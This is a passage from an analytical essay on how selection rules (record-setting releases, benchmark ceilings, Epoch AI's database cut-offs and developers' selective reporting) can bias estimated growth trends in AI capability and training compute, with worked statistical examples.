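To see what this does to a slope, suppose that developers release one model a month and that the typical horizon doubles every six months. Let the score be the base-2 logarithm of the horizon, so that one point is one doubling. The noise follows a Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve that approximates the best of many draws, as when a developer tries many versions of a model and releases the best. The chance that all of the first n models score below x is then

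exp(−Σ exp(−(x − mᵢ)/s))

where mᵢ is the trend at model i, apart from a constant, and s is the scale of the noise, here one doubling. The sum can be written as exp(−x/s) × Σ exp(mᵢ/s), so the best of the n scores also follows a Gumbel distribution, centred on s log Σ exp(mᵢ/s) instead of mₙ. The chance that the newest model is the best one is

P = exp(mₙ/s) / Σ exp(mᵢ/s)

With Gumbel noise, the best score has the same distribution whichever model achieved it. A new record therefore exceeds the average for its date by

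mean noise of a record = s log(1/P)

| Month | Chance that the new model sets a record | Mean score of all models | Mean score of records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| 13 | 17% | 2 | 3.75 |
| 25 | 16% | 4 | 5.86 |
| 37 | 15% | 6 | 7.87 |

Over the first year, the records seem to double every 3.2 months, nearly twice as fast as the typical model. They double every 5.7 months over the second year and every 6.0 over the third. The first model is a record whatever it scores, so its noise averages zero. Later models need increasingly positive noise to set a record, until the gap between records and trend settles at about 1.87 doublings, or a factor of 3.7. After that, selection still raises the records by this factor but no longer affects their slope.

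About eight of the first 36 models set a record. A line fitted to the records from many repetitions of this history gives a doubling time of 4.7 months. Leaving the first year out of the fit, while still requiring later models to beat that year's records, gives 5.8 months. A record rule makes the slope too steep, but only near the start, whereas a fixed cut-off makes it too shallow.

This effect can explain little of METR's long-run trend. The series began with GPT-2, which was a frontier model in 2019 rather than an average one. The estimated horizon also grew by 14 to 17 doublings, from half a second or three seconds for GPT-2 (METR treats the difference as unimportant) to 17.4 hours for the longest estimate by April 2026. Even the full 1.87 doublings would be about an eighth of that growth.

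### The best models and all models

For tracking what the most capable AI can do, a record set by an unusually good model is a correct data point, and only luck in the measurement is an error. METR says its error bars have historically been about a factor of two in each direction, but models share much of that error because they attempt the same tasks. If the sampled tasks happen to be easy for AI, every horizon comes out too long, and the order of the models hardly changes. When METR reran the original tasks for five models on new evaluation software, the estimates moved by 5% to 35%. Most records in this series probably reflect real differences in ability.

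The two trends can differ for as long as the series runs. If the number of releases in the example doubled every year, the best score would gain an extra s log 2, or 0.69 doublings, a year. The frontier would then double every 4.5 months, while the typical model would still double every six. The average can also slow down even if every kind of model keeps improving at the same rate. Suppose that small, cheap models are two doublings behind large ones, and that their share of releases grows from 20% to 60% over two years. The average then loses 0.8 of the four doublings it would have gained, and its doubling time rises to 7.5 months.

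### Benchmark ceilings

When a model completes nearly every task in a suite, it fails too few to show the task length at which its success rate drops to 50%. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The suite had only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of them. In May 2026 METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. To raise that limit, timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of skilled work.

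A horizon above the ceiling is censored from above, and dropping such models turns the censoring into truncation. *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026) follows METR's fitting rule and omits every model whose estimated horizon exceeds 16 hours. This can't have changed its estimated doubling time of 129 days much, since METR's largest estimate was only 17.4 hours, but the same rule would seriously distort the trend once many models had passed the ceiling.

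Suppose that typical horizons are 2, 4, 8 and 16 hours at four dates, four months apart. Each date has the same number of models, and the noise is normal with a standard deviation of one doubling. Dropping everything above 16 hours removes 2% of the models at the second date, 16% at the third and half at the last. A least-squares fit to the rest gives a doubling time of 5.2 months instead of 4. Entering the dropped horizons as exactly 16 hours gives 4.6 months. A Tobit model with an upper limit would recover the 4-month doubling time in a large sample. METR publishes enough data to fit one, because it also lists the models above the ceiling.

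In some benchmarks, selection lowers the starting score instead. Kwa and colleagues note that the makers of certain tests, including Humanity's Last Exam, filtered out questions that existing models could answer. Suppose that a model never solves half of the candidate questions and solves each of the others half the time. One round of filtering removes the quarter of the questions that it answers correctly, so it scores zero on the rest. If it took the test again, it would score about 17% on average without having improved. METR does not filter in this way, but it says that it mostly builds tasks that models cannot yet do and might manage within one or two years, and that some selection bias is possible.

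### Epoch AI's inclusion rules

Epoch AI, a research organisation, keeps a database of over two thousand machine-learning models. To be included, a model needs only reliable documentation, a component that learns, and evidence that someone trained it. Most of the selection happens when Epoch AI marks several subsets of the database. Two of the rules for these subsets use training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations in training, measured in FLOP.

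| Subset | Current rule | Cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Large-scale | Trained with over 10^23 FLOP | Fixed |
| Frontier | Among the top 10 by training compute when released | Rises as larger models appear |
| Notable | Advanced the state of the art, over 1,000 citations, historical relevance or significant use | None in compute |

A moving cut-off changes the shrinkage formula for the logged slope. Let the cut-off rise at the rate γ while the mean of all models rises at β. Differentiating the logged mean, μ + σλ(z), now gives

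slope of the logged mean = (1 − w)β + wγ, with w = λ(λ − z)

The fitted growth rate is a weighted average of the growth of the models and the growth of the cut-off, with weight w on the cut-off. If the cut-off lies two noise scales above the mean, w is 0.89, so the fitted rate depends mostly on the growth of the cut-off.

In the next table, the average model's training compute grows 3.2-fold a year, and the noise scale is a factor of ten. The cut-off starts at 10^23 FLOP, a hundred times the average, and the growth rates cover four years.

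| Cut-off | Yearly growth of the cut-off | Yearly growth of the average selected model |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | None | 1.3-fold |
| Rises with the average model | 3.2-fold | 3.2-fold |
| Rises with faster-growing leaders | 5-fold | 4.8-fold |

In this example, the large-scale subset would miss most of the growth. The frontier subset would show growth close to that of the leaders, which is accurate for the leaders but too high for the field as a whole. The same would be true of a database that included only computing clusters with at least 1% of the largest cluster's capacity. A new cluster three times the size of the previous largest would immediately triple the cut-off.

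Under the frontier rule, a looser version of the record rule, a model has to beat all but nine others. The first ten models in the series qualify automatically, so its early years can show the same excess growth. Epoch AI has also loosened the rule, from the top 5 in April 2025 to the top 10 on its current page. For the same dates, a newer download would therefore include smaller models than an older one.

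Analysts can avoid these problems because the rules and the excluded models are public. They can run an ordinary regression on every model in the database that has a compute estimate, or work out the cut-off for each release date and use it in the truncated likelihood. The regression would describe the models that Epoch found and whose compute it could estimate, which may differ from the full set of models that developers trained.

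The notable subset is harder to correct, because a model can qualify in several ways. Epoch AI also lists a development cost of over one million dollars as a criterion. If the price of computation halves every two years, a million dollars buys 41% more of it each year, so this fixed sum sets a compute cut-off that rises over time. A model released last month is unlikely to meet the citation criterion, because it has had no time to collect 1,000 citations. For a trend in compute, the probability that a notable model is recorded is therefore unknown and may change with the date.

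Even a list defined by a fixed compute threshold may miss some models above it. Epoch AI identified 33 publicly disclosed models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP, partly by searching benchmark scores for candidates. A model that used that much compute but performed badly would be easier to miss. Using the list to study how performance depends on compute would therefore make large models look better than they are.

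### Results that developers hold back

Developers have many more runs and models than they publish, and outsiders rarely know how they choose which to publish. Suppose a developer tests a model under five settings, the scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 2 points, and the developer announces the highest. The announced score is then 2.3 points too high on average. This doesn't affect the trend if the developer always tries five settings. But if it tries 20 for its next model, the average excess grows to 3.7 points, and the new model appears 1.4 points better even if it is no better.

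Secrecy can also make high scores less likely to be reported. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR access to internal evidence and had the right to redact it. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and said the aim was to protect confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Under such a rule, the most impressive results may be the least likely to appear. This would violate the assumption that a higher score never makes reporting less likely, which helped to identify a trend when the reporting rule was unknown.

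METR published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know what kinds of evidence are missing, which they could not learn from a truncated log, but they don't have the scores or dates needed to fit a Tobit model.

The assessment's chart of Anthropic's models shows how much a trend can depend on which points are included. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redrew it using only public models, only one model family, and the largest family available at each date. METR had argued against the idea that progress was only a jump when the larger Mythos models arrived. dprkay found that a jump followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before fitted the points quite well. Two unreleased versions on the chart differed from public models of the same date by only 1.6 to 1.7 points, or about three weeks of progress at the chart's rate of 29 points a year. For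 those two dates, a chart of public models alone would have been nearly as informative.

Developers sometimes publish weaker results. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI says its models do less well on real tasks assigned by its employees than on the easier, more checkable tasks in METR's original suite. To make a trend estimable with an ordinary regression, a developer would have to report such results for every model, on the same tasks and with failed runs included.
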